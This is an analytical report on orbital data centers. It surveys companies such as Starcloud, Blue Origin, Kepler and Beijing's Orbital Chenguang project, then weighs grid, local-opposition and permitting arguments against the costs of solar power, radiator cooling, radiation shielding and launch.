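Starcloud has done more in orbit than most of its rivals, though still on a small scale. After running Gemma, Starcloud-1 used nanoGPT, a program popular for teaching, to train a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. On the ground, one data center GPU can train a basic Shakespeare model with nanoGPT in a few minutes. The test showed that an ordinary AI chip can complete a short training job in orbit, but not that orbit is a good place to train large models.

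Venture capital funds Starcloud's work. The company raised $170 million in March 2026 from investors led by Benchmark and EQT Ventures, bringing its total since founding to $200 million, according to Z potentials' *17个月估值11亿美元，一家独角兽的豪赌* (2026). In August it raised another $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion, according to Jewett's *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* (2026). The $450 million total is about 5% of Orbital Chenguang's credit lines, but it is equity rather than potential loans.

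Starcloud has asked the FCC to approve 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts, according to *Data Centers in Space* (Rising, 2026). That is about 227 kilowatts each, nearly twice the average for SpaceX's AI1. Starcloud-3, the model it plans to mass-produce, is designed to fly on Starship, and the company is building a factory for it in Washington state. Starcloud is also working with Nvidia on a space version of the Vera Rubin platform, the chip family SpaceX has chosen.

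Starcloud's early designs showed a single 5-gigawatt structure with solar and cooling panels about 4 kilometers on each side. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, and his colleagues still talk about city-sized data centers, but the company has applied for a license for a constellation of separate satellites, like SpaceX's.

### Blue Origin's Project Sunrise

In March 2026 Blue Origin asked the FCC for permission to launch 51,600 computing satellites into sun-synchronous orbits, a plan it calls Project Sunrise. The FCC has not approved the plan, and none of the satellites has flown.

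Blue Origin's main advantages are its own large rocket, New Glenn, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, who has financed the company for more than two decades and can wait longer for a return than most venture funds. Project Sunrise's computing satellites would rely mainly on TeraWave to exchange data with the ground. TeraWave is a separate network of 5,408 communications satellites that Blue Origin plans to start launching in late 2027, whereas SpaceX already has Starlink.

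If each satellite had as much power as AI1, the constellation would supply about 6 gigawatts. That is only a rough guide to the scale of the request.

### Kepler and Axiom Space

Kepler Communications, a Canadian company, has 44 GPUs in orbit on ten satellites launched in January 2026. That is more than Google and Starcloud have flown, but the chips are much smaller. Kepler uses Nvidia Orin processors, which are designed for robots and vehicles and draw tens of watts each. At 60 watts each, all 44 would need about 2.6 kilowatts, less than half of Chenguang-1's peak power.

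Kepler's main business is relaying other satellites' data to the ground by laser. The GPUs let it process some of that data for customers on the way, rather than handle work sent up from Earth. Private investors had put more than $200 million into the company by 2023. Relay fees also give it income that doesn't depend on demand for AI computing.

Axiom Space, a Houston company building a commercial space station, launched its first two computing nodes alongside Kepler's satellites and uses the same laser network. It had sent a small prototype to the International Space Station in 2025. Axiom gets its money from private investors and NASA contracts for other work, such as spacesuits. Its nodes are meant for customers that already operate in space, including the military, so they don't have to compete with data centers on the ground.

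### Smaller companies and a European study

Orbital, an American startup with no connection to Orbital Chenguang, raised $5 million in June 2026. That can pay for a small team and perhaps part of a test satellite, but not for a data center.

The satellite maker Muon Space plans a much larger spacecraft called Condor-Ultra. It would pack flat and fill Starship's cargo bay, according to Aviation Week's *Muon Space Plans ‘Starship-Class’ Orbital Data Center*. Like Starcloud-3, it would need Starship, which belongs to a competitor and is still in testing.

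The European Union paid about €2 million for ASCEND, a feasibility study led by the satellite maker Thales Alenia Space. The study ended in 2024 with a proposal for robots to assemble large data centers in orbit, starting with 10 megawatts in 2036 and reaching one gigawatt by 2050. Beijing's target is to reach one gigawatt by 2035, 15 years earlier.

### Three ways to arrange the computers

| Design | Main examples | Connection between computers | Main difficulty | Best use |
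|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate satellites | SpaceX, Starcloud | Long laser links | Slow when a model needs several satellites | Inference on models that fit on one satellite |
| Tight cluster | Google | Short, very fast laser links | Keeping dozens of satellites in formation | Inference on very large models; medium-sized training jobs |
| Large platform | Beijing's project, ASCEND | Cables | Assembly in orbit | Training large models |

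Separate satellites are the easiest to start with. Each can begin work soon after launch, and if one fails, the operator loses only that satellite's capacity. *谷歌太空原型数据中心完成在轨 AI 测试，卫星 TPU 生成太空主题俳句* (杨, 2026) lists Starcloud and another startup, Cowboy Space, as companies that run inference on single satellites. This design becomes less limiting as satellites get bigger. AI1, for example, is planned to carry 72 GPUs.

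A tight cluster makes sense for models too large for one satellite, because it could divide a model among several satellites with little delay. Light crosses 200 meters in less than a millionth of a second, but takes about 16 milliseconds to travel between satellites spread evenly around an orbit, as in the example from Wang and colleagues. A cluster could also train models, but 2.3 megawatts would be far too little power to train the leading ones, which takes hundreds of megawatts.

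Clusters and platforms are both more vulnerable to interruptions than satellites that work separately. A separate satellite that overheats can pause without affecting the others, but in a training run, all the chips would have to wait for one that paused. Li and colleagues conclude that software for orbital computing has to cope with changing power, temperature and connections.

Google's team rejects the large platform because people or robots would have to assemble it in space, it would be harder to steer around debris, and its structure would add weight. These are good objections, but the added weight is not decisive, because a platform can also save weight by sharing equipment that every satellite in a cluster has to carry. China also has much more experience with docking than Google has with formation flying.

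Beijing's design still has the advantage of fast cables. If Google's short links work in orbit at close to 10 terabits per second, that advantage will shrink a lot, and assembling a thousand modules will be harder to justify. The pair of linked satellites due in 2027 is therefore an important test for the Beijing project too.

Getting data to and from the ground remains a problem for both clusters and platforms. The fastest laser link from low orbit that Google's team cites is a NASA test at 200 gigabits per second, a fiftieth of what one link inside the cluster should carry. This matters little for text or for many scientific calculations with short inputs and long running times, but orbit would be a much worse fit for processing large video archives from the ground.

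Operators could also combine the designs. Wang and colleagues propose using separate satellites to answer quick requests and relay data, and tight clusters in dawn-dusk orbits for heavier computing. SpaceX already has Starlink as the relay network for such a system, while Google would have to build one or pay another company to carry its data.

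## Would computing in orbit solve the problems of data centers on Earth?

Computing in orbit would solve only some of these problems, and the case for it is stronger in the United States than in China. A data center in orbit would not need a grid connection or a town's consent. But American companies are already bypassing the grid with gas turbines, years before computing satellites could help on a large scale. China is adding power plants so fast that a shortage of electricity does little to explain its plans for computing in orbit.

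### What Voyager's chief executive said

Semafor's April 2026 report on Orbital Chenguang's credit lines cited Dylan Taylor, chief executive of the American space company Voyager Technologies. Taylor argued that orbital data centers would solve three problems of data centers on Earth: their need for energy, opposition from neighbors and regulatory hurdles.

Taylor had been more cautious about timing in a CNBC interview on 5 February, available as Manifest Space's *Voyager Technologies' CEO & Chairman Dylan Taylor on Starlab Space Station* (2026). Asked whether the technology could mature in a couple of years, Taylor replied, "A couple of years is aggressive." Taylor said SpaceX first had to fly Starship often enough, and engineers then had to solve cooling, which Taylor thought would be easier for many small satellites than for one large data center.

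Voyager would profit from a boom in orbital computing. It controls Starlab, a private space station due to launch in 2029, and Taylor told CNBC that the station could house a data center because it would have more power than a satellite. Voyager also makes laser communication equipment and has had a small cloud computer on the International Space Station since about October 2025. Its shares closed at $26.87 the day after the interview, according to RTTNews' *Voyager Technologies CEO Flags Cooling As Key Hurdle For Space-Based Data Centers* (2026), below the IPO price of $31. Taylor therefore had good reason to play down the cooling problem, which makes the warning more credible.

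Taylor also spoke of generating and processing data in space. This on-board processing is useful, but it takes almost no load off power grids on Earth.

### Waiting for the grid

Data centers on Earth do face an energy problem. *Large Load Reform* (Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist) reports that developers in some American regions wait as long as seven years to bring a new data center online. A lack of power plants is only part of the reason. IFP's *Fast and Secure Grid Interconnection for American AI Leadership* (2026) notes that the process for connecting large users delays some AI data centers by years, even where power is technically available.

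Regulators are trying to speed up grid connections. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told six grid operators, which serve nearly two-thirds of American demand, to show that their rules met five criteria for connecting large users quickly and fairly. Majkut and colleagues compared each operator's existing rules with each criterion and found that the rules plausibly met it in only 6 of 30 cases. PJM, the largest operator, proposed in November to study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review, as Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That would shorten the paperwork, but new power lines would still take years to build.

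Building in orbit is unlikely to be quicker. A developer who joined a seven-year queue today would get power in late 2033, about when SpaceX has to have its first Starmind satellite in service. SpaceX hopes to launch much sooner, but a few early satellites at 120 kilowatts each would not replace a campus that needs hundreds of megawatts.

### Building power plants next door

Many companies now generate their own electricity for data centers instead of waiting for a grid connection. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, developers built four such data centers in 18 months, with a combined capacity of 2 gigawatts. In Virginia, Vantage Data Centers brought in eight gas turbines after the local utility said it could not connect the site for many years.

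The largest of these projects are xAI's Colossus 1 and 2, near Memphis, where nearly 60 gas turbines supply 1.5 gigawatts. SpaceX, which has the biggest plans for computing in orbit, now owns xAI and has therefore met much of its need for power by burning gas. Matching the turbines' output would take about 12,500 AI1 satellites.

Estimates of how much on-site power is coming vary because they count different things:

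| Source | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | On-site gas power planned at data centers worldwide | 114 gigawatts |
| Cleanview | Self-generation planned at 59 American data centers | About 90 gigawatts |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2026 | Firm orders in the supply chain for on-site power | 75 gigawatts |
| Cleanview | On-site power likely to be running in the US by the end of 2027 | 5 to 13 gigawatts |

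The plans for on-site gas power are the weakest evidence. *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF counted only 2 gigawatts running worldwide and about 7.5 gigawatts under construction. Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, calculates that the 59 projects make up more than a quarter of all planned American data center capacity, but some have no tenant and may never be built. The orders described in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) are stronger evidence because they are binding. Even the lowest forecast, 5 gigawatts by the end of 2027, is five times what the Beijing project aims to have in orbit by 2035.

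On-site plants also have problems. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline that would have fueled a 2.45-gigawatt plant for one of OpenAI's Stargate data centers. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius is struggling to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant it needs to fulfill a contract with Microsoft. These obstacles support Taylor's argument, since a solar array in orbit needs neither a pipeline nor an air permit.

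Some grid operators also offer, or are developing, faster or cheaper connections for customers who agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power. That could suit AI training, which can pause and resume.

So far, these limits have slowed construction but not stopped it. The property firm CBRE reported record data center construction in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026). Only 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets was vacant, so customers would probably welcome more computing from any source that could match the price.

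Philip Johnston of Starcloud goes much further, predicting in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that most new computing capacity will go to space within a decade. He says the biggest constraint on the ground is the slow pace of building energy infrastructure. Starcloud has a commercial interest in such a shift, and Johnston expects the company to serve mainly other spacecraft in the near term.

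### Can neighbors stop a data center?

Local opponents can often stop data center projects, at least for a while. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI company 10a Labs, found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025 (*Q1 2026*, 2026). The second-quarter figures were lower, at 45 projects and $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). But those 45 were more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

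The totals overstate the loss of computing power because they count delayed projects along with blocked ones. A delayed project may still be built, and a developer turned away by one county can try another.

Moving is getting harder, though. On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored restrictions in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and others banned all data centers. Some of the votes were only advisory, and most took place in small communities.

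Independence County, Arkansas, has a moratorium on data centers until 2031 because its water supply is limited, although nobody had proposed building one there, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). The briefing also links to New York's announcement of a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind.

Texas may matter most, because it has more planned on-site gas power for data centers than any other state. In the summer, its outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, paused grid connections and ordered an audit of projects. His elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, as Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

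Moving data centers into orbit would remove most of what these voters object to. A satellite uses no local water and makes no noise once it is in space. It also doesn't raise household electricity bills, a major grievance about data centers on Earth. Wholesale power prices have risen by as much as 267% in areas around data centers, according to Majkut and colleagues.

Data centers in orbit would cause problems for other people instead. Frequent launches would bring noise and road closures to towns near launch sites, and astronomers and environmental groups already object to Starmind. They have much less power than an Ohio town, because no local vote can keep a satellite out of orbit. Taylor is therefore largely right that moving to orbit would let companies avoid being blocked by neighbors, though it would not end the opposition.

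### Fewer permits, and all of them federal

| Subject | American data center on the ground | American data center in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Local zoning and building permits | None for the satellite, but factories, launch sites and ground stations need them |
| Electricity | Grid connection, or air permits for on-site turbines | None |
| Water | Often a state or local permit | None |
| Radio | None | FCC license and registration with the ITU |
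| Launch | None | License from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| End of life | Ordinary demolition and waste rules | Debris plan that satisfies the FCC |

A third agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, works with the FCC to protect the federal government's satellite systems (Tokos, 2026, *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*).

Orbital data centers need fewer permits, and the federal government controls nearly all of them, which may be a bigger advantage than the number. An administration that wants orbital data centers can approve them itself, and SpaceX got permission for a million satellites in ten months. On the ground, counties decide on zoning, states regulate what utilities charge their customers, and FERC can change only part of the system. *Data centers aren't getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* (Allsup,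 2026) describes the rules for developers on the ground as more fractured than ever.

SpaceX's case may not be typical, because the FCC's chairman openly favored the company. Blue Origin applied in March and is still waiting. Even SpaceX needs further approval for its higher orbits.

The rules are also likely to get stricter. Forethought counts the lack of permitting delays as an advantage that orbit "currently" has. Orbit has that advantage partly because no large orbital data center exists yet. Tokos wants American agencies to form a joint task force to study whether such projects are feasible and how they affect competition and the environment. Each new satellite raises the collision risk for the rest, which gives other operators a reason to demand tighter limits as constellations grow.

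### China has more power to spare

Zhang Shancong, who leads the Beijing project, gives reasons much like Taylor's: data centers on the ground take up land, use a lot of energy and run into limits on cooling, though the energy argument is the weakest of the three in China.

China had about 3,900 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2025, roughly 540 gigawatts more than a year earlier. The United States had about 1,300 gigawatts and added about 53 gigawatts of large power plants that year, a tenth of China's increase.

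Those figures overstate China's lead somewhat, because most of its new capacity was solar and wind, which on average produce far less than their rated power. But China's electricity consumption also grew much more, by about 500 terawatt-hours in 2025, compared with about 100 in the United States. China's increase was larger than the 415 terawatt-hours that all the world's data centers used in 2024.

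Land and cooling are problems in Beijing, which has restricted new data centers since 2018, but they are much less serious in China as a whole. Since 2022, China has used a national program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" to steer data centers toward inland regions with more land and cheaper power. Ulanqab, a cool and windy city in Inner Mongolia about 300 kilometers from Beijing, already has large data centers. A signal can travel from Beijing to Ulanqab and back through optical fiber in about 4 milliseconds, the same time it would take to reach a satellite 600 kilometers overhead and return.

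Avoiding local opposition and permitting is also a weaker reason to put data centers in orbit in China's case. Residents cannot vote to ban a data center, and a local government that wants one can usually find a site. Satellites may even be harder to get approved, since ADA Space has permission for only a small fraction of the constellation it wants.

Johnston argues that the stronger, steadier sunlight in orbit is an advantage even where land and energy are plentiful. That could apply to China too, but only if launches are cheap, because the argument is about cost rather than scarcity. China's AI development is limited more by its supply of advanced chips, which moving data centers to orbit would not increase.

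### What else could China want?

Chinese engineers most often justify computing in orbit by saying that on-board processing would let them use more of the data that satellites already collect. The first phase of the Beijing project also focuses on on-board processing. Surplus electricity in Inner Mongolia doesn't weaken this motive, because the bottleneck is the link from the satellite to the ground.

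Officials also want to build an industry. The project is part of Beijing's innovation plans, and the city bodies behind Orbital Chenguang are responsible for science, technology and a high-tech district, not for the power supply. Semafor, citing SpaceNews, linked the credit lines to China's wider ambitions in space. Even if the data center never reaches a gigawatt, the project could still leave Beijing with companies that make better solar arrays, radiators and laser terminals.

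Outside analysts also cite strategic motives, including competition for orbits and the military uses that NSDPI describes. The military motive is plausible because a satellite that can detect a forest fire in its own images could be adapted to find ships. But the Chinese projects describe civilian uses, and their published plans do not show how much military demand there is.

China is probably also motivated by rivalry with the United States. If SpaceX makes orbital computing cheap, a country that has not tested the technology would be years behind, and a few test satellites are an inexpensive way to reduce that risk.

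These motives could outlast the American ones. If data centers in the United States could connect to the grid quickly and local opposition faded, American private investors would have less reason to pay for computing in orbit. Beijing could keep funding its project to support its space industry, even if electricity on the ground stayed plentiful.

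## Can computing in orbit be powered, cooled and paid for?

Engineers could power and cool a data center in orbit, but nobody can yet build one at a competitive price. A gigawatt data center would need roughly 4 to 6 square kilometers of solar panels and a smaller area of radiators. At today's launch prices, just launching a gigawatt of AI1 satellites would cost about as much as a complete gigawatt data center on the ground, including its chips. Cheaper rockets alone would not make orbital computing competitive, because the satellites must also become much cheaper.

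### How big would the solar panels be?

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces the Sun. Solar cells turn only part of that into electricity. For a recent Starlink model, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume that the cells are 22% efficient and cover 90% of the panel:

1,361 × 0.22 × 0.90 ≈ 270 watts per square meter

One gigawatt would then take 3.7 square kilometers. SpaceX is designing AI1 around a slightly lower figure, 250 watts per square meter, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). That is 4 square kilometers per gigawatt, or about 600 square meters for one AI1 at its 150-kilowatt peak. The best space solar cells are about 30% efficient and would need only 2.7 square kilometers per gigawatt, but they cost far more per watt.

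A real data center would need more than this, because some of the power never reaches the chips. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, adds a quarter for pumps, steering, communications and other equipment. It also allows for wiring losses and for panels that produce 15% less by the end of their lives. The result is 5,640 square meters for each megawatt of computing, or 5.6 square kilometers for a gigawatt.

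These figures are for a dawn-dusk orbit. In an ordinary orbit at 550 kilometers, a satellite can spend up to 36 minutes of each 95-minute lap in shadow. By Turyshev's formula, its panels would have to be about 57% larger, because in sunlight they must both run the computers and recharge the batteries.

Batteries would add roughly 6 to 15 kilograms per kilowatt, if each kilogram stores 200 watt-hours. The higher figure is more realistic for long missions, because a satellite charges and discharges its batteries about 5,500 times a year and they last longer when they discharge only partly each time. Batteries that heavy would double the weight of a satellite as light as AI1 is meant to be.

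### Why doesn't cold space cool a computer?

Deep space is about 3 kelvin, or −270°C, but a vacuum can't carry heat away, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot.

A satellite can still radiate heat away, but only slowly. If a 1-kilowatt chip in a package 10 centimeters square could lose heat only by radiation from its top surface, it would have to reach about 900°C to shed all its heat. It would fail long before that, so a satellite has to spread the heat over a much larger area. Starcloud's first satellite could not run its GPU around the clock because it got too hot, as the company had expected, according to the magazine article *Crunching the numbers*.

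The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the area a radiator needs:

P = εσA(T⁴ − T₀⁴)

- P is the heat the radiator sheds, in watts.
- ε (epsilon) is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the surface radiates. A good coating reaches about 0.9.
- σ (sigma) is a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
- A is the radiating area in square meters. A flat panel that radiates from both faces counts twice.
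- T is the temperature of the radiator, in kelvin.
- T₀ is the temperature of whatever the radiator faces, also in kelvin.

If the radiator faces only deep space, T₀⁴ is negligible. At 300 kelvin (27°C), each square meter radiates 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 300⁴, or 413 watts. At 350 kelvin (77°C), it radiates 766 watts. Raising the absolute temperature by a sixth nearly doubles the output because output increases with the fourth power of temperature.

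In low Earth orbit, though, a radiator also absorbs heat. Turyshev assumes that it takes in 150 watts per square meter from the Earth, the Sun and the rest of the spacecraft, which is equivalent to setting T₀ to about 233 kelvin (−40°C).

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed into deep space | Radiating area for 1 GW | Heat shed near the Earth | Radiating area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 413 W/m² | 2.4 km² | 263 W/m² | 3.8 km² |
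| 350 K (77°C) | 766 W/m² | 1.3 km² | 616 W/m² | 1.6 km² |

The radiator has to be cooler than the chips for heat to flow out of them, which limits how hot it can run. Forethought notes that modern AI chips slow down at about 83 to 85°C, and that liquid coolant usually runs 15 to 25 degrees cooler than the chip. It puts the practical limit for the coolant at about 40 to 60°C.

### Do Chenguang-1 and AI1 obey the law?

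Zhang's figure of 500 watts per square meter for Chenguang-1 still looks plausible after allowing for heat from the Earth. If the radiator emits from one face and absorbs as much heat as Turyshev assumes, it would have to be at about 63°C, which leaves the chips little margin. If it emits from both faces, 24°C would be enough. At 500 watts per square meter, a gigawatt would need 2 square kilometers of radiator, about half the area of its solar panels.

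AI1 has a 110-square-meter radiator, which SpaceX designed to shed about 1,400 watts per square meter. That is 154 kilowatts in total, just above the satellite's peak power. The radiator can shed that much because it radiates from both faces and flies edge-on to the Sun. If it is also edge-on to the Earth, each face would absorb about 55 watts per square meter, and the radiator would settle at about 56°C with 120 kilowatts of computing and 74°C with 150 kilowatts.

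AI1's average load is therefore within Forethought's limit, but its peak of 150 kilowatts is above it. AI1 can probably run at that peak only in bursts, unless its chips tolerate warmer coolant than usual.

In a 2026 analysis, the consultancy BCG assumes that a 100-kilowatt satellite needs a radiator of about 400 square meters. That works out to 250 watts per square meter, close to what one side of a radiator sheds at 27°C near the Earth. AI1's radiator has less than a quarter of that area per kilowatt of average power, mainly because it runs hotter and radiates from both sides. BCG sees SpaceX's design as a sign that cooling may be maturing faster than expected.

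Tokos is more skeptical and cites a calculation that one orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet (0.2 square kilometers) of radiators. But at Chenguang-1's rate of cooling per square meter, that area could cool 100 megawatts. Tokos also warns that ultraviolet light damages radiators. White coatings do darken in sunlight and then absorb more heat, but flying the radiators edge-on to the Sun reduces the problem.

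A radiator's weight and risk of leaks matter more than its area. A tiny meteoroid or piece of debris can puncture a coolant pipe, and a bigger radiator gets hit more often. Turyshev concludes that large radiators need separate sections that valves can close off, which adds weight. AI1 has redundant pumping loops to guard against the same risk of punctures.

The International Space Station's radiators, designed in the 1990s, shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram. Forethought thinks carbon-fiber panels could shed 170 to 360, though nobody has flown such panels at the scale of a data center. Forethought estimates that using the old designs instead would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, or $3.5 billion at $100.

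### How much shielding do the chips need?

Google's proton test suggests that ordinary AI chips can survive five years in orbit, but only if they are shielded by the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum. Turyshev puts the five-year dose behind only a few millimeters of aluminum at about 5,000 rad for a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 kilometers, nearly seven times what Google expects with its thicker shield.

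The memory in Google's chip began to show problems at 2,000 rad, a dose it would reach after about two years behind the thinner shield. At 1,200 kilometers, where Turyshev expects 12,000 to 20,000 rad in five years, it would reach that dose in less than a year.

Thicker shielding adds little weight if it covers only the computer. Going from 3.5 to 10 millimeters of aluminum adds about 18 kilograms per square meter, or roughly 90 kilograms for a computer with 5 square meters of outer surface. That is about 4% of AI1's likely weight.

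Google's test is better evidence for a shielded satellite than BCG's much more pessimistic assessment. BCG says that unprotected electronics can fail within 30 to 50 days, but no operator would fly a data center chip without protection.

### What happens when nobody can replace a chip?

AI chips fail often even on the ground. Forethought cites a Meta cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100s that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Technicians there could replace the broken parts. Without repairs, a satellite whose chips failed at Meta's rate of about 9% a year would lose 38% of its computing power in five years.

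Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. That is probably too cautious, because 38% is the loss at the end of the five years and the average over that period is about 20%. An operator could make up for the average loss with 25% more satellites. Turyshev's formula gives nearly the same result, with each unit of computing costing 27% more if 10% of capacity fails each year.

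Starcloud's Philip Johnston told McKinsey that the company is unlikely to use repair robots on its first few generations of satellites. The satellites would carry spare capacity, route work around broken parts and burn up in the atmosphere after about five years.

An AI chip also stays competitive for about five years, so a satellite's short life wastes few good chips. But it does waste the solar panels and radiators, which are lost with the old chips. For data centers on the ground, Forethought spreads the cost of buildings, power and cooling over 20 years, during which the owner can install several generations of chips.

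Delays make this worse, because the company has to choose a satellite's chips before final assembly and testing, and then wait for a rocket. If it takes a year to get them into service, newer chips may already be on sale. Turyshev calculates that if chips improve by 20% a year and 10% of satellites fail each year, the combined penalty rises from 27% to 93%. This overstates orbit's disadvantage compared with the ground, because chips there also go out of date.

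### What does it cost to launch a watt?

The launch cost depends on two numbers, the satellite's weight per kilowatt and the price of launching a kilogram:

launch cost per watt = kilograms per kilowatt × price per kilogram ÷ 1,000

Chenguang-1 weighs about 400 kilograms and has a peak power of 6 kilowatts, or about 67 kilograms per kilowatt. SpaceX has not published AI1's weight, but it has given a power density of 70 kilowatts per ton, which Tom's Hardware also reports. That is about 14 kilograms per kilowatt, so the satellite would weigh roughly 2.1 tonnes if the figure refers to peak power.

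Figures for today's launch price vary. SpaceX lists a Falcon 9 launch at $74 million for up to 22 tonnes, or $3,360 per kilogram if the rocket is full. Forethought and BCG use about $1,500 per kilogram, which is closer to the $1,800 that Google's team calculates for the larger Falcon Heavy.

| Satellite | Kilograms per kW | Launch cost per watt at $3,360/kg | At $1,500/kg | At $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
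| Chenguang-1 | 67 | $224 | $100 | $13 |
| Turyshev's typical design | 40 | $134 | $60 | $8 |
| Starlink V2 mini (estimated power) | 21 | $69 | $31 | $4 |
| AI1 | 14 | $48 | $21 | $3 |

At the Falcon 9 price, launching satellites like Chenguang-1 would cost $224 per watt, or $224 billion per gigawatt, which is 27 times Orbital Chenguang's credit lines. Chenguang-1 is a small test satellite, and nobody intends to build a data center from thousands of copies. But the comparison with AI1 suggests that the Beijing project has as much to gain from lighter satellites as from cheaper rockets. Matching AI1's weight per watt would cut its launch bill by almost four-fifths at any launch price.

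### Can a satellite really be as light as AI1?

SpaceX's figure is ambitious. Turyshev estimates 17 kilograms per kilowatt for the solar panels and 12.5 for the radiators, which together are twice AI1's total. Including the structure, engines, communications and computer housing raises the estimate to between 34 and 59 kilograms per kilowatt.

Turyshev assumes solar panels that produce 100 watts per kilogram. AI1's panels would then weigh 1.5 tonnes, and its radiator would add about half a tonne, leaving almost nothing for the computer. A ground-based Nvidia rack of similar power weighs about 1.4 tonnes. At 165 watts per kilogram, the top of Turyshev's range, nearly 700 kilograms would be left for everything but the panels and radiator. AI1 therefore needs panels at least that light and a computer much lighter than a normal rack.

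The target may be achievable. The Starlink V2 mini already weighs about 21 kilograms per kilowatt, if outside estimates of its power are right, and it carries large antennas that AI1 won't need. Starcloud has set a similar goal for Starcloud-3, with 200 kilowatts in about three tonnes, or 15 kilograms per kilowatt. But neither AI1 nor Starcloud-3 has flown, and spacecraft usually gain weight during development.

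*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes reducing mass by placing chips between a layer of solar cells and a radiator, in panels of 1 to 4 square meters. The radiator would also serve as the frame for the cells, replacing a separate panel structure, and the satellite would not need long power cables.

A solar panel with chips built into it could also cool them. The panel already has to radiate away the sunlight it absorbs, and running some of that energy through chips first changes the total heat little. The panel would settle at roughly 60°C. But the chips would be spread over hundreds of square meters, which makes fast connections between them harder. Google's team also expects designs to merge panels and chips eventually.

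### What does Google's $200 threshold include?

Google's team calculated that if launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram, launching a Starlink-type satellite would cost about $810 a year per kilowatt of power, with the cost spread over five years. That is comparable to the roughly $570 to $3,000 a year that American data centers pay per kilowatt of electricity. At today's launch prices, launching the satellite would cost $14,700 a year per kilowatt.

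The comparison is between the cost of launching a satellite and the cost of electricity on the ground. It leaves out the cost of building the satellite, including its solar panels and radiators. It also leaves out the chips that both kinds of data center need, and the buildings and cooling equipment needed only on the ground. Google's team says this is not a full economic analysis. Harper notes in *The $200/kg Threshold* that people sometimes repeat the number as if it proved that a data center in space would beat one on Earth.

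How launch costs compare with electricity costs also depends on the satellite. At $200 per kilogram, launching AI1 would cost about $570 a year per kilowatt, about the same as the cheapest electricity in Google's comparison. Launching Chenguang-1 would cost about $2,700 a year per kilowatt, close to the most expensive.

Forethought finds that solar power in orbit would cost the same as off-grid solar power on the ground at a launch price of about $250 per kilogram. For a whole data center in orbit to match the cost of one on the ground, the launch price would have to be about $100 per kilogram.

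### Why do the cost studies disagree?

Estimates of what a gigawatt in orbit would cost range from less than a data center on the ground to eight times as much.

| Source | Launch price | Cost of 1 GW in orbit | Cost of 1 GW on the ground | Period | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSDPI | $1,600/kg | $135.6 billion | $16.6 billion | 5 years | Left out |
| Forethought, conservative | $250/kg | $48.2 billion | $36.8–42.5 billion | 5 years | Included |
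| Forethought, median | $100/kg | $35.0 billion | $36.8–42.5 billion | 5 years | Included |
| BCG, today | About $1,500/kg | $660–750 billion | $230–300 billion | 20 years | Included |

**The price of the satellite.** NSDPI takes its figures from a calculator by the engineer Andrew McCalip. Launch prices explain only part of the difference between these figures and Forethought's. Even with launch at $1 per kilogram, McCalip's model gives $58.9 billion for a gigawatt without chips. Forethought's median scenario gives $9.4 billion, excluding $25.6 billion for chips.

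Most of that gap comes from the cost of building the satellites. NSDPI uses $22 per watt, an estimate for the Starlink V2 mini, and assumes the satellites are in sunlight only 60% of the time. A dawn-dusk orbit would cut the $58.9 billion to about $36 billion, still almost four times Forethought's figure. Forethought therefore assumes satellites that cost far less per watt than the ones SpaceX builds today.

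The result from McCalip's calculator depends heavily on the assumptions entered. *Crunching the numbers* used a launch price of $200 per kilogram and got $12.1 billion for a gigawatt, less than the cost on the ground. With NSDPI's other assumptions, the same launch price would give about $68 billion, so the article must have used much cheaper satellites, more sunlight or both.

NSDPI also treats $1,600 per kilogram as the expected price of a fully reusable Starship. That looks far too high, since Forethought expects full reuse to bring the cost below $100 per kilogram. In NSDPI's optimistic case, with launches at $30 per kilogram and satellites at $10 per watt, computing in orbit costs $15.4 billion, slightly less than on the ground.

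**Satellites can fail while their chips still work.** BCG estimates that computing in orbit now costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground. Chips make up about half of the orbital cost, or at least $330 billion per gigawatt over 20 years. That is more than BCG's estimate for an entire data center on the ground, so BCG must be assuming that operators in orbit buy many more chips.

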